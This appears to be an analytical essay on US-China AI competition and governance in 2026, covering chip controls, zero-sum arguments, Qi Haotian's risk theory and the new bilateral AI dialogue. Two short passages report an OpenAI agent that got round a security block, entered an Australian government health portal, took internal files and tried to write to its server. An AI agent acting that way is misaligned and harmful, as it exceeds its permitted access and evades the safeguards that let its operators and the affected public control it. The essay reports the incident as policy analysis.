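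Cai calls advanced chips, including their manufacture, memory and software, China's most conspicuous bottleneck. American Compass argues for a total ban, while Cai opposes the controls, but it agrees with her on this point. It says Chinese AI chips are at least one generation behind American ones and their production is severely constrained. Lu and Cai Yue are more optimistic and think Huawei and another Chinese company, Cambricon, are gradually narrowing the gap with Nvidia.

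The controls have therefore probably limited China's supply of good chips more than the quality of its best models. Clever engineering, open research and distillation can improve a model without many more chips, but they are less help to a company that wants to serve hundreds of millions of users at once.

It is also uncertain how much of China's drive for self-reliance the controls caused. The translator at Tracking People's Daily thinks Beijing wants technological autonomy and would not let the country depend on American chips even if Washington sold them freely. If so, the critics can't blame all of China's chip programme on American restrictions. But Chinese companies often preferred Nvidia's products, and the controls gave them a commercial reason to rely less on American chips, as their government already wanted.

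Cai warned that outside pressure may spur Chinese progress, but that this effect is "not automatic". If local governments and companies all build the same things, or settle for poor substitutes, the pressure could make the gap permanent. The success of Chinese models, which Lü treats as proof that the blockade sped China up, shows only that the blockade didn't stop them. A better test of his claim will be whether Chinese factories can produce advanced chips in large numbers, at a reasonable cost and without foreign machines, sooner than they would have tried to if Nvidia had stayed in the market.

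## Whether the AI contest is zero-sum

American export controls make the most sense if every Chinese gain in AI is a loss for the United States. Chinese scholars and officials often reject this "zero-sum" thinking, but they don't all use the term in the same way. Some are talking about which country ranks first, while others are talking about safety or about benefits such as income and better medicine.

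### Rank, benefits and safety

Rank is zero-sum by definition, because one country can take first place only if another moves down. The benefits of AI usually aren't zero-sum. If a Chinese company publishes a model that helps doctors read scans, American patients can gain without Chinese patients losing anything. Safety is zero-sum in some cases but not in others. Cai Cuihong's comparison with missiles suggests that a new weapon threatens only the other side, while an AI malfunction can harm both.

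In *A “Turning Point” for Chinese and American AI?*, China's state broadcaster CCTV (2026) retold a CNN story about one such malfunction. An American patrol on the high seas prepared to board a merchant ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear material. Just before the operation, an officer checked again and found that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

Earlier in 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had signed a strategy for an "AI-first" military and promised to win the race for military AI. That race is zero-sum because only one country can be first. But China gained nothing when an American chatbot misidentified a ship's cargo. If the ship had been Chinese and its crew had resisted, both governments would have faced a crisis that neither wanted.

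A shared danger doesn't guarantee cooperation. Suppose, in an invented example, that two countries can each either test their military AI fully or rush it into service. They divide 10 points for rank. If they make the same choice, each gets 5. If only one rushes, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each decision to rush also creates a danger that takes 2 points from each country.

| Choice | Rank (US, China) | Cost of danger to each | Net result (US, China) |
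|---|---|---|---|
| Both test fully | 5, 5 | 0 | 5, 5 |
| Only the US rushes | 8, 2 | 2 | 6, 0 |
| Only China rushes | 2, 8 | 2 | 0, 6 |
| Both rush | 5, 5 | 4 | 1, 1 |

The rank points always add up to 10, but the total of the net results ranges from 10 down to 2. Both countries would be better off if both tested fully, yet each does better by rushing, whatever the other does, because it gains 3 points of rank and loses only 2 to the danger it creates. If that danger took 4 points from each country instead, neither would rush, even without an agreement. Whether they rush therefore depends largely on how dangerous each government thinks rushing is and how much it cares about rank.

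### Who comes first

Yan Xuetong cares most about rank. In Delhi he put AI and cyberspace at the centre of the contest, according to ThePrint, but he still expects some agreed limits on AGI. These views are compatible because rivals for first place can both want to avoid a disaster.

China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the relationship should be "a race of catching up with one another", not a wrestling match with a winner and a loser (*China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI*, 2026). Runners can compete without tripping each other up, and they may all run faster for the competition, but only one can win, so rank is still zero-sum. Babic and Wong (2026), of the University of Hong Kong, call the word "race" a misnomer. They were responding to critics, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had accused Donald Trump of selling out national security by letting Nvidia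 sell H200 chips to China.

Huang Ping, assistant dean of the public policy school at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, sees much higher stakes. (He is not the Huang Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who wrote about the Thucydides trap.) Laura Zhou (2026) reported in *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’ China cannot afford to lose* that he calls the AI contest a "knockout game" in which China could lose its technological sovereignty and national security. He thinks defeat might even weaken China's position on Taiwan.

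Huang believes that losing first place would be a disaster, but the policies he recommends aim to help China do better rather than to hold America back. He wants China to back open-source AI, which people in other countries, including America, could also use. He also wants to move basic research from state universities, whose bureaucratic targets he blames for stifling creativity, to leading technology companies.

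Dingding Chen and his co-authors reject the question of who is winning as an oversimplification, because they expect AI's future to lie in many specialised systems. If they are right, there will be many rankings instead of one, and China could lead in factory robots while the United States leads in drug design. Each ranking would still be zero-sum, but neither country would have to lose in all of them. The argument would fail if one general system became the best at most tasks. Even if none does, governments could still add up the separate results and ask who is ahead overall, as Yan does when he compares national power.

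### Who gains

Di Dongsheng wants China to seize market share in AI, which is zero-sum between suppliers. The customers gain, however, because a country that gets Chinese AI below cost is receiving a subsidy from China. Di also thinks AI is replacing scarcity with abundance. Among conflicts over benefits, he worries most about the one between the people who control AI and the people it controls. He expects AI to destroy jobs without creating many new ones, so a country could win the international contest while most of its citizens became worse off.

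Zheng Yongnian, dean of the school where Huang works, makes the fullest case that both countries can gain. In an August 2026 speech, *Rebalancing the World Economy Must Go beyond China and the United States*, he traced their trade and technology disputes to imbalances that governments have not fixed since the 2008 financial crisis. The United States tried to revive manufacturing and China tried to raise consumption, but both fell short. Zheng proposed expanding the world economy by helping poorer countries develop, so that they can afford to buy more of what the world produces.

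He thinks AI fits this plan because the two countries have taken different routes. He describes the American route as closed, expensive and suited mainly to rich economies, and the Chinese route as open, cheap and better suited to poorer ones. *AI follows a ‘mass route’ with stronger application potential*, a policy newsletter's summary of his views, presents the two routes as complementary rather than purely competitive.

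China and the United States would complement each other best if each stayed in its own markets, but both are courting the same customers. When a Chinese and an American company bid for the same contract in Brazil, their different strengths give the Brazilians a better choice, but only one company wins it.

In September 2026, around Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Zheng gave a series of interviews to the *Greater Bay Area Review*. In one, translated as *Why China-US Decoupling is Unworkable* (Zhou Zhou, 2026), he pointed out that direct trade between the two countries still exceeded $550 billion the previous year, despite American attempts to separate their economies. He added that complete separation would be difficult even in high technology.

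The figure shows that the countries have not separated, but it doesn't rule out that they could. Trade was about $690 billion in 2024 by China's customs figures, so it fell by about a fifth in a year. Much of the remaining trade has little to do with AI. American farmers could keep selling soya beans to China long after the two countries stopped sharing chips and models.

Zheng estimates that the two countries compete fairly fiercely in only 20 to 30 per cent of their economies, according to Zhou Zhou's *Great Powers Don't Fall* (2026). But those areas include chips and rare earths, which manufacturers in many other industries need. Zheng defends China's limits on rare earth exports as "stopping war through strength", a response he says Beijing uses only under pressure. That is a reasonable account of deterrence, but it also means that each government can use the countries' mutual dependence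 against the other.

Zheng doesn't expect complete openness either. In the Chinese text *After the Leaders' Successful Meeting* (2026), he says China would not lightly put the best American chips into its most sensitive systems, even if Washington agreed to sell them. American agencies are just as wary of Chinese technology. He calls such caution normal and necessary. He therefore considers only a complete break "unworkable" and accepts a partial one.

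The English translation makes Zheng's view seem further from Yan's than it is. It uses the term "de facto G2", which Yan and Wang Jisi both reject. Zheng's Chinese text uses *liang chao* ("two superpowers"), a term that does not imply leading the world together and that Yan could accept.

Even if both countries gain, they may not gain equally. Suppose a research agreement would be worth 10 to the United States and 15 to China. A government that cared only about its own gain would sign. But if American leaders counted each of China's 5 extra points as a loss of 3, the agreement would be worth 10 minus 15, or minus 5, to them, and they would refuse. Political scientists call this a concern with relative gains, and it can stop governments from taking benefits that both could have.

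Yan said in Delhi that governments increasingly limit what they buy abroad in the name of "economic security", and that this trend would become wider and more persistent. Companies often disagree. Li Yan, who heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at a state think tank in Beijing, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, gives an example in *Why Cling to Old Thinking in a New Age of Intelligence?* (2026). When Washington threatened in July 2026 to restrict American developers' use of Chinese open models, nearly 200 American start-ups wrote to the government to object. They evidently thought Chinese progress was helping them.

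### Who is in danger

Like Cai, Li argues that AI's dangers cross borders so easily that no country can secure itself alone. She accepts technological competition as normal but objects to turning it into a zero-sum struggle between camps. She blames only the United States for this zero-sum thinking, although Huang's knockout game and Di's land-grab are Chinese examples of it.

Zheng sees dangers in openness as well as in confrontation. He told his interviewer that publishing a model's weights does not have to mean releasing everything without conditions, and that unrestricted openness would make risks hard to manage because destructive groups can use AI too. He wants ordinary citizens to help decide where the limits should be, since AI will affect all of them. He also finds it useful that American technology companies disagree about open models, because a country where everyone held the same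 view would be harder to deal with.

In an earlier interview, presented in Geopolitechs' *Zheng Yongnian*, he hoped that talks on AI would not become a new nuclear weapons negotiation. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher, uses the same comparison more hopefully. He told CCTV that Washington and Moscow managed to cooperate against nuclear war at the height of their hostility, and that no country today wants AI to take over. Hinton's parallel works for the danger of an AI takeover but less well for AI as a whole, because governments also want to spread AI's benefits, which nobody wanted to do with hydrogen bombs.

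Zhang Yue makes the related point in Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* that cooperation on shared risks matters more as the rivalry grows. Cooperation probably also becomes harder. In the invented example, a country gains 3 points of rank by rushing. If fiercer rivalry raised that gain to 5, a danger that takes 4 points from each country would no longer be enough to deter a country from rushing.

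### Qi Haotian's risk theory

In *Beyond Dualism* (2025), Qi Haotian of Peking University tries to explain why the same countries cooperate on some uses of AI and compete over others. He argues that a single scale from competition to cooperation can't describe such relationships. The United States and China compete over military AI but have agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. American allies cooperate closely while quarrelling over sales of chip-making machines. His theory covers states, large companies, and bodies such as the European Union.

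Qi sorts these relationships by two features of the risks involved. One is how serious the harm could be, leaving out its probability because that overlaps with the other feature. He classes military systems, power grids, medical decisions and sensitive personal data as high-risk, and music recommendations, stock control and most educational software as low-risk.

The other feature is how easily people can identify the risk. Engineers can often find coding errors, data leaks and hardware faults early through tests and audits. They have more trouble finding harms that build up slowly, appear only in particular settings or arise when several systems interact. Qi's examples include complex military uses, decision-support software and effects on social ethics.

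He thinks a risk that is easy to identify helps rivals trust each other, or at least see the same threat, while a hidden one makes them suspicious. The severity of the harm affects how far they cooperate or draw apart. Together, these two features produce four types of relationship.

| | Higher risk | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier to identify** | Regulated prevention (negative cooperation) | Joint development (positive cooperation) |
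| **Harder to identify** | Racing confrontation (tendency towards conflict) | Cautious isolation (tendency to decouple) |

Regulated prevention is "negative" cooperation because the partners want to prevent something rather than build something together. Qi's main case is AI in nuclear forces. Even governments that distrust each other have reason to keep talking about it, and experts have discussed using the Cold War hotline as a model. His civilian case is the EU-Japan agreement on moving data across borders, which came into force in 2024 and is based on similar privacy standards.

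In joint development, failures do limited damage and engineers can find them, so partners share more freely. German and Chinese companies working on digital factories exchange technical standards and ways of predicting faults. In green agriculture, richer countries help poorer ones use AI to monitor crops, irrigate precisely and forecast pests, and international organisations coordinate the work.

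Racing confrontation covers large language models and much of military modernisation. Qi describes an American belief that whoever wins in AI will dominate global development, and says DeepSeek's success in early 2025 strengthened Washington's wish for controls. Automated cyberattacks and autonomous weapons could go out of control and start or widen a war. The US Navy and Army have warned staff that generative AI is not yet reliable enough, but great powers are still tempted to race because they fear falling behind.

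Qi's main example of cautious isolation is the electricity that AI uses. The International Energy Agency warned in early 2024 that widespread use of AI could greatly increase demand for power. Because this extra demand doesn't directly threaten national security, he argues, governments have mostly acted alone and have little motive to build computing centres together. More efficient models such as DeepSeek's may not help, since cheaper AI could lead people to use so much more of it that total consumption rises, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox.

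A relationship can also change type. Better tests might reveal a hidden danger and turn a race into regulated prevention, or a new ability might make a harmless system dangerous.

### Who decides how high a risk is

Qi treats the ease of identifying a risk as fairly objective, but he thinks judgements of its severity also depend on culture, values, institutions and power. In practice governments make those judgements, and they can consider the same kind of data low-risk with one partner and high-risk with another. Qi writes that the United States worries less than China and Europe about data security. That fits American dealings with Europe, but Washington spent years trying to keep Chinese companies away from American data, as Ziyuan Wang's study of the two countries' digital separation describes.

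This risks circular reasoning. If an analyst decides that a technology is high-risk because two governments are racing over it, the race can't then count as evidence for the theory. In a fair test, independent experts would rate the risks first, and the analyst would then compare their ratings with what governments do.

Some of Qi's cases don't fit his definitions. He lists decision-support software and complex military uses among the risks that are hard to identify, which should put AI in nuclear command under racing confrontation, but he places it under regulated prevention. In the nuclear case, the possible result, a nuclear war, is easy to identify, but the fault that might cause it is not. Electricity use poses the opposite problem, because it is easy to measure. Governments may also no longer consider it minor, now that power shortages are holding back AI's growth.

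Most of Qi's evidence for a race over large language models concerns American fear of losing first place, rather than accidents or misuse. Better testing can reduce the safety risk from malfunctions, but not the risk of falling behind. Even if engineers found every flaw in the best American and Chinese models, both governments would still want theirs to be the better one.

His choice of countries also makes it hard to separate the effect of risk from that of friendship. The racing cases centre on the United States and China, but the two countries don't work together in any of his examples of joint development. The EU and Japan cooperate on both high-risk and low-risk matters, perhaps because they already trust each other. The best evidence for his theory would come from following the same pair of countries through all four types.

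### When the two sides disagree

Qi expects that when a risk is easy to identify but the parties disagree about its severity, the less worried side will want cooperation and the more worried side will take precautions. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, because it judged American protections inadequate. The two sides reached a new arrangement in 2023 after Washington improved those protections. The EU, the more worried side, got much of what it wanted because it controlled the legal transfer of European data, which the United States needed. Neither China nor the United States has such obvious leverage over the other's military AI.

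Disagreement is more dangerous when the risk is also hard to identify. In Qi's account, the United States stresses keeping autonomous weapons under control, while Russia sees them as a possible "game changer" and resists international limits. The two may then take different precautions and misread each other's. But Russia might agree about the danger and still think the military advantage is worth it. In the invented example, a government that rushes may be underestimating the 2 points of danger, or it may want the 3 points of rank. Sharing test results would help only if the government is underestimating the danger.

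### One technology in two boxes

Qi classifies uses rather than inventions, so the same technology can fall into two of his categories at once. Military AI, for example, appears under both regulated prevention and racing confrontation. A chatbot that suggests recipes is low-risk, but the chatbot in the American patrol's intelligence report nearly caused an armed boarding.

This makes the theory more realistic but harder to apply. A government can cooperate on AI for farming and compete over AI for weapons only if it can keep the two uses separate. If one general model can do both jobs, cautious officials will judge it by its most dangerous use and may replace joint development with controls. Open weights make the uses even harder to separate.

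Recent accidents allow a partial test of Qi's claim that relationships change as risks become easier to identify. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting Australian medical data got round a security block and entered a government health data portal, according to CCTV. It obtained internal files and tried to write to the server, and OpenAI apologised publicly in September. That month China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, which fits Qi's theory. But they had agreed to this in principle in May, before the Australian break-in, so that accident can't have been the original reason. Hegseth also kept his plan to win the military race.

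## Rules for AI rivalry and the official talks of 2026

In the January 2026 summary that Jia presents, Yan Xuetong forecasts that by 2035 China and the United States may have agreed on norms for developing and using AI and AGI, even as they continue to compete. The two governments would first agree on these norms between themselves and then offer them to other countries as a model, much as Washington and Moscow promoted nuclear non-proliferation. Yan expects similar norms for cyberspace, meant to keep a cyberattack from leading to a military clash.

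### The nuclear precedent

The two superpowers worked in the order Yan describes. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts of a non-proliferation treaty to a disarmament conference in Geneva, leaving the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. Almost every country has since joined, though China and France, which already had nuclear weapons, waited until 1992.

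But the treaty mainly restricted other countries. It let the five states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament, while inspectors checked the rest. An AI agreement would have to restrict the two countries that wrote it, because the AGI that Yan fears would most likely come from an American or Chinese developer. A closer parallel is the series of treaties that Washington and Moscow began signing in 1972 to limit their own missiles. Those treaties depended on each side being able to check on the other.

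The United States and the Soviet Union also shared an interest in limiting the number of nuclear states, whereas today Washington promotes American AI abroad and Chinese companies give away their models. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua thinks sharing open-source technology could help narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. Beijing could hardly support a treaty that reserved the best AI for two states.

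### What inspectors can count

Yan doesn't explain how either government would check that the other was keeping its word. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as about enough for a country's first bomb. Seismometers in other countries record underground nuclear tests. But a company can train and test an AI model without using any rare material or producing a signal that foreigners can detect.

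Chips are the easiest part of AI to count. After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that the American licensing system for Nvidia's H200 capped sales to China at half of Nvidia's sales in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to verify each shipment, and buyers had to certify that they would not put the chips to military use. Inspectors can therefore count chips from a single cooperative seller, but they miss smuggled chips and those Huawei makes. Their counts also reveal less as China buys fewer American chips, and by November Chinese companies were ordering few H200s, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

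A limit based on computing would also weaken over time. Suppose a treaty banned training runs above a fixed amount of computing, and better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability each year. After three years, a run at the legal limit would produce a model that would have needed eight times as much computing when the treaty began. The negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit to preserve its effect.

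Outsiders can't measure a secret model's abilities, so the rules most likely to work in the next few years are ones that need little checking.

### The Tsinghua proposals

Several scholars at Tsinghua have made proposals of this kind. In the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, Xiao Qian warns that as AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, governments may mistake a malfunction for an attack. She is most concerned about AI-assisted cyberattacks and the misuse of AI in biology, which could give small groups abilities that once required a state laboratory.

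Xiao wants more expert talks on the most advanced AI, better channels for reporting major incidents, and joint discussions of how to test models for safety. She also suggests confidence-building measures for military AI and cyberspace, which are steps that reassure a rival without requiring either side to disarm.

Sun is more cautious about military matters. He thinks the two governments should build on principles they already share rather than rush into detailed military talks or technical cooperation. The main one is that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Sun wants the two governments to persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt it too, and perhaps to extend it to other strategic weapons. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Instead, he proposes breaking those systems and possible conflicts down into steps, identifying the risk at each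 one and agreeing on red lines.

Outside military affairs, Sun proposes shared ways of grading AI risks and joint work on disaster forecasting, epidemic warnings and farming. He also wants the two countries to discuss how to protect workers whose jobs AI replaces. He hopes they will come to see each other as "co-risk bearers", though he denies that this would make them a G2.

Lu Chuanying points out that China's strategic documents don't explicitly use the concept of AGI. This is an obstacle to Yan's forecast, because the two governments can't write norms for AGI until they agree on what the term covers. Lu doesn't propose any rules in his chapter.

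These proposals differ greatly in how much each government would have to trust the other. The table includes two stricter measures that could follow from them: sharing test results for unreleased models and limiting autonomous conventional weapons.

| Measure | What each government would have to rely on | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange methods of testing models | Its own engineers, who can try the methods at home | Little |
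| Keep humans in charge of nuclear launches | The other's wish to avoid an accidental nuclear war | Little |
| Report AI incidents | The other's willingness to call, answer and give useful details | Some |
| Share test results for unreleased models | The other's honesty about its best technology | A great deal |
| Limit autonomous conventional weapons | The other's obedience to a rule that outsiders can hardly check | A great deal |

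Promises are easiest to keep when they require the least change in behaviour. The nuclear principle is as hard to verify as limits on autonomous drones, but neither government has much reason to break it, since no leader gains by letting a machine start a nuclear war. A government might well cheat on drone limits, because drones that choose their own targets could win a battle.

An incident channel needs more than a telephone line. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent inside a power company's network and think an attack and an accident are equally likely. Washington calls to say it was an accident. An attacker would say the same, so the call alone leaves the chance of an attack at 50 per cent. Suppose Washington also hands over the agent's records and a way to shut it down. If an innocent government would always do this and an attacker would do it one time in five, the chance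 of an attack falls to about 17 per cent. This can reassure the Chinese officials even if they don't trust the Americans, because they can check the records and see whether the agent stops.

### Seven years of unofficial talks

Scholars and former officials have discussed many of these ideas in a "Track 2" dialogue, where they can talk without committing their governments. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, began the dialogue in October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by mid-2026, continuing through the pandemic and two changes of American president.

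Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, was among its leaders. In December 2020 she and John Allen, then president of Brookings, wrote in the magazine *Noema* that participants had discussed making some targets off limits to weapons that use AI. Like a limit on autonomous drones, such a rule would be hard to check before a war, though a violation would sometimes be obvious afterwards.

According to Xiao and colleagues, each side has published research reports and three reports on AI terminology. Definitions matter because a Chinese officer and an American one could both promise "human control" and mean different things. One might mean that a person must approve every strike, and the other only that a person can call it off.

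It is hard to tell how much the dialogue has influenced official policy. Governments later adopted a principle on nuclear weapons and an incident channel that resemble ideas experts had discussed, but officials could have thought of them independently. Xiao, who has taken part in such talks, has an interest in finding them useful. Even so, her claim that experts on both sides share many fears suggests that the main obstacles to agreement are political.

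### From Geneva to Beijing

The United States and China held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from the White House and State Department met a Chinese team led by the Foreign Ministry to discuss the technology's risks and global governance. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry, and the two governments published separate accounts of the meeting. Sun writes that the meeting made AI a standing item in official talks, but the governments held no second round before Joe Biden left office.

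In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sun calls this a clear red line, but Qi Haotian explains in the same collection why it may not be enough. AI can enter a nuclear system at many points besides the launch button, for instance by sorting satellite images or recommending a response. If a president has ten minutes to decide and sees only what an AI system has selected, the president still makes the decision, but the system has shaped it. Sun's idea of examining each step separately is a sensible answer to this problem, though it would require both armed forces to discuss some of their best-kept secrets.

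Officials remained interested in AI talks after Donald Trump returned to office. After he met Xi in Busan, South Korea, in 2025, both sides said they would pursue mutually beneficial cooperation in AI. At their May 2026 meeting in Beijing they agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. The Next Web reported that the meeting had produced no schedule, working group or signed text.

Analysts disagreed about how much the summit had achieved. A May 2026 commentary from Fudan University called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising and said the summit had put AI into a more pragmatic framework. One contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, published by Stanford University's DigiChina forum, saw the start of institution-building as one of the summit's important but less noticed achievements. CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic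 Stability in Beijing* was more sceptical. It called the new trade bodies "a management device" and said the planned Board of Trade would probably deal with goods such as farm produce and leave AI, advanced chips and military technology "outside the room".

### The September summit and the standing dialogue

Four months later, the two governments did discuss AI in their trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the dialogue took place during the eighth round of economic consultations, held in the United States shortly before Xi's state visit. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it, according to the commerce ministry's statement on China National Radio. China's spokesman called it the first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism, which is consistent with the two governments having already met on AI in Geneva in 2024.

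Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The governments then turned the single meeting into a continuing dialogue, with another round due in November, and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They gave the dialogue different names. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government announcing an "AI Dialogue".

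Huizhong Wu of the Associated Press (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the two governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. She found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some experts thought the working groups could stop problems from escalating.

Putting the trade negotiators in charge of AI has advantages, because He Lifeng and Scott Bessent are senior enough to reach their presidents quickly and already meet often. But neither commands soldiers or runs an AI company. If an autonomous American drone damaged a Chinese ship, officers from the two countries would need to talk within minutes, and it is unclear which channel they would use.

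Linking the two subjects also means that a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt talks on safety, and an emergency channel is of little use if one side closes it when relations deteriorate. Beijing has suspended useful contacts over other disputes before. It cancelled several kinds of military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, and it suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to the island.

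Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement and urged the two governments to talk regularly. Regular talks would help with the problem in the power-company example, because officials who had exchanged accurate reports about small accidents would have some basis for judging a report about a large one.

### What counts as an incident

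Neither government has said publicly what it must report. The Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian spoke to people involved in the talks and then set out three aims for the next round in *What Will the November China-US AI Dialogue Discuss?* A person close to the Chinese negotiators said the two sides had very little time in September, so they planned to take up specific problems in November.

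The first aim was a common way of grading risks, including definitions of "major risk" and serious loss of control. The second was a set of rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what would happen if a government failed to report. The third was to place AI governance in wider exchanges, with full Chinese participation and a voice for more countries.

The channel's value would depend on which incidents had to be reported. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health portal. The system was American and the victim was a third country, so a narrow rule would not have required Washington to tell Beijing. A broad rule would have given Chinese experts useful evidence about how agents fail, but American officials might have hesitated to describe the weakness the agent had exploited.

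Penalties for failing to report would be even harder to agree on. A government can fail to report an accident because a company hid it from them, and its rival usually can't prove that the government knew. Before agreeing on penalties, negotiators would need each country to have rules requiring companies to report accidents to their own government.

Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation might be slow but that his state could go first, building trust and a framework that others could later copy. Since many leading American AI companies are based in California, the state could exchange testing practices with Chinese regulators, but it couldn't make commitments on the Pentagon's behalf.

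In *What Should the China-US AI Dialogue Discuss Next?*, a November article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, the law scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that the governments instead discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would address risks earlier than incident reporting does, but it would also interfere more with companies, making it harder for an American president who dislikes regulation to accept.

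Bessent had already moved slightly in that direction. In a New York speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), also on ChinaTechNews.com. Such an exchange would be close to Xiao's proposal on safety testing, though it would not require any company to run the tests.

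### The promise on military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told an American television channel that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, and would move towards the extension that Sun had proposed.

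However, Bessent described the agreement in two ways. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". Under the first version, a ship's automatic defences might need a person's approval before firing at an incoming missile. Under the second, a general could order an attack and leave thousands of smaller choices to machines.

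The second version would require little change in American practice. As Qi explains, a Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials must review some of these weapons before the military develops and fields them. China also says military AI should stay under human control, so both governments could announce the agreement without cancelling any weapons.

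The published Chinese account is also vaguer than Bessent's. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting, Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and said AI must always remain under human control, while Trump listed "super intelligence" among the fields where he wanted more cooperation. The report mentions no agreement on military decisions. The two leaders may well have reached one in private, but officers in either country have no clear rule to follow until both governments publish the same text.

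There was some progress the same day toward bringing in other nuclear powers, as Sun had hoped. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reported that the three presidents had reached agreements on energy and nuclear risks. That gives Washington, Beijing and Moscow a place to discuss human control over nuclear weapons, if they choose to.

By early December, neither government had published results from a separate November round of the AI dialogue. The subject came up in Shenzhen, but Yuyuan Tantian's detailed questions about grading and reporting still have no public answers.

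### Two leaders with different views of AI

The journalist James Palmer argues that Trump and Xi see AI differently, and their public remarks support him. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reported after the Washington summit that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi stresses human control. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasted this public position with the talks Trump's own officials were holding.

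In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two governments have begun talks nine years before Yan's 2035 deadline, but they can't start the second stage of his forecast, jointly seeking the world's support, while one of them rejects global rules. Trump is due to leave office long before then, so the forecast could still come true.

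Some agreements are possible despite different views of AI. A president who thinks AI is safe can still want a warning if a Chinese system is running out of control in an American network. The disagreement matters more for rules that would slow companies down, because Trump sees speed as the way to win. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Xiao thinks this habit of treating China only as a rival leaves too little room for cooperation on safety.

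Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over advanced chips and export controls remained unresolved in Shenzhen. The governments have kept their safety talks going anyway. Separating the talks from these disputes makes them easier to start but limits what they can achieve, since a rule about how much computing a company may use would reopen the dispute over chips.

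Da Wei, who directs the Tsinghua center, is moderately hopeful. In an interview for Yicai Global's *China-US Ties Prove More Resilient Than Expected, Tsinghua Scholar Says* (2026), he said economic relations had proved stronger than he and others had expected because both sides had learned how much separation costs. He thinks most of the separation that was going to happen already has. His evidence is about trade. He was much less optimistic about AI, calling the rivalry there "almost a zero-sum game" that leaves little room for negotiation.

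He still sees two common interests, keeping AI under control and preventing terrorists, criminals and companies from misusing it, and expects future negotiations to concentrate on these. Misuse by criminals may be easier to negotiate. In Shenzhen Xi said that the two countries had cooperated well against drugs and telephone and online fraud, so their police already have some experience of pursuing the same people. American politics could complicate the talks. The Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, which Yicai Global described as a new uncertainty in American policy towards China.
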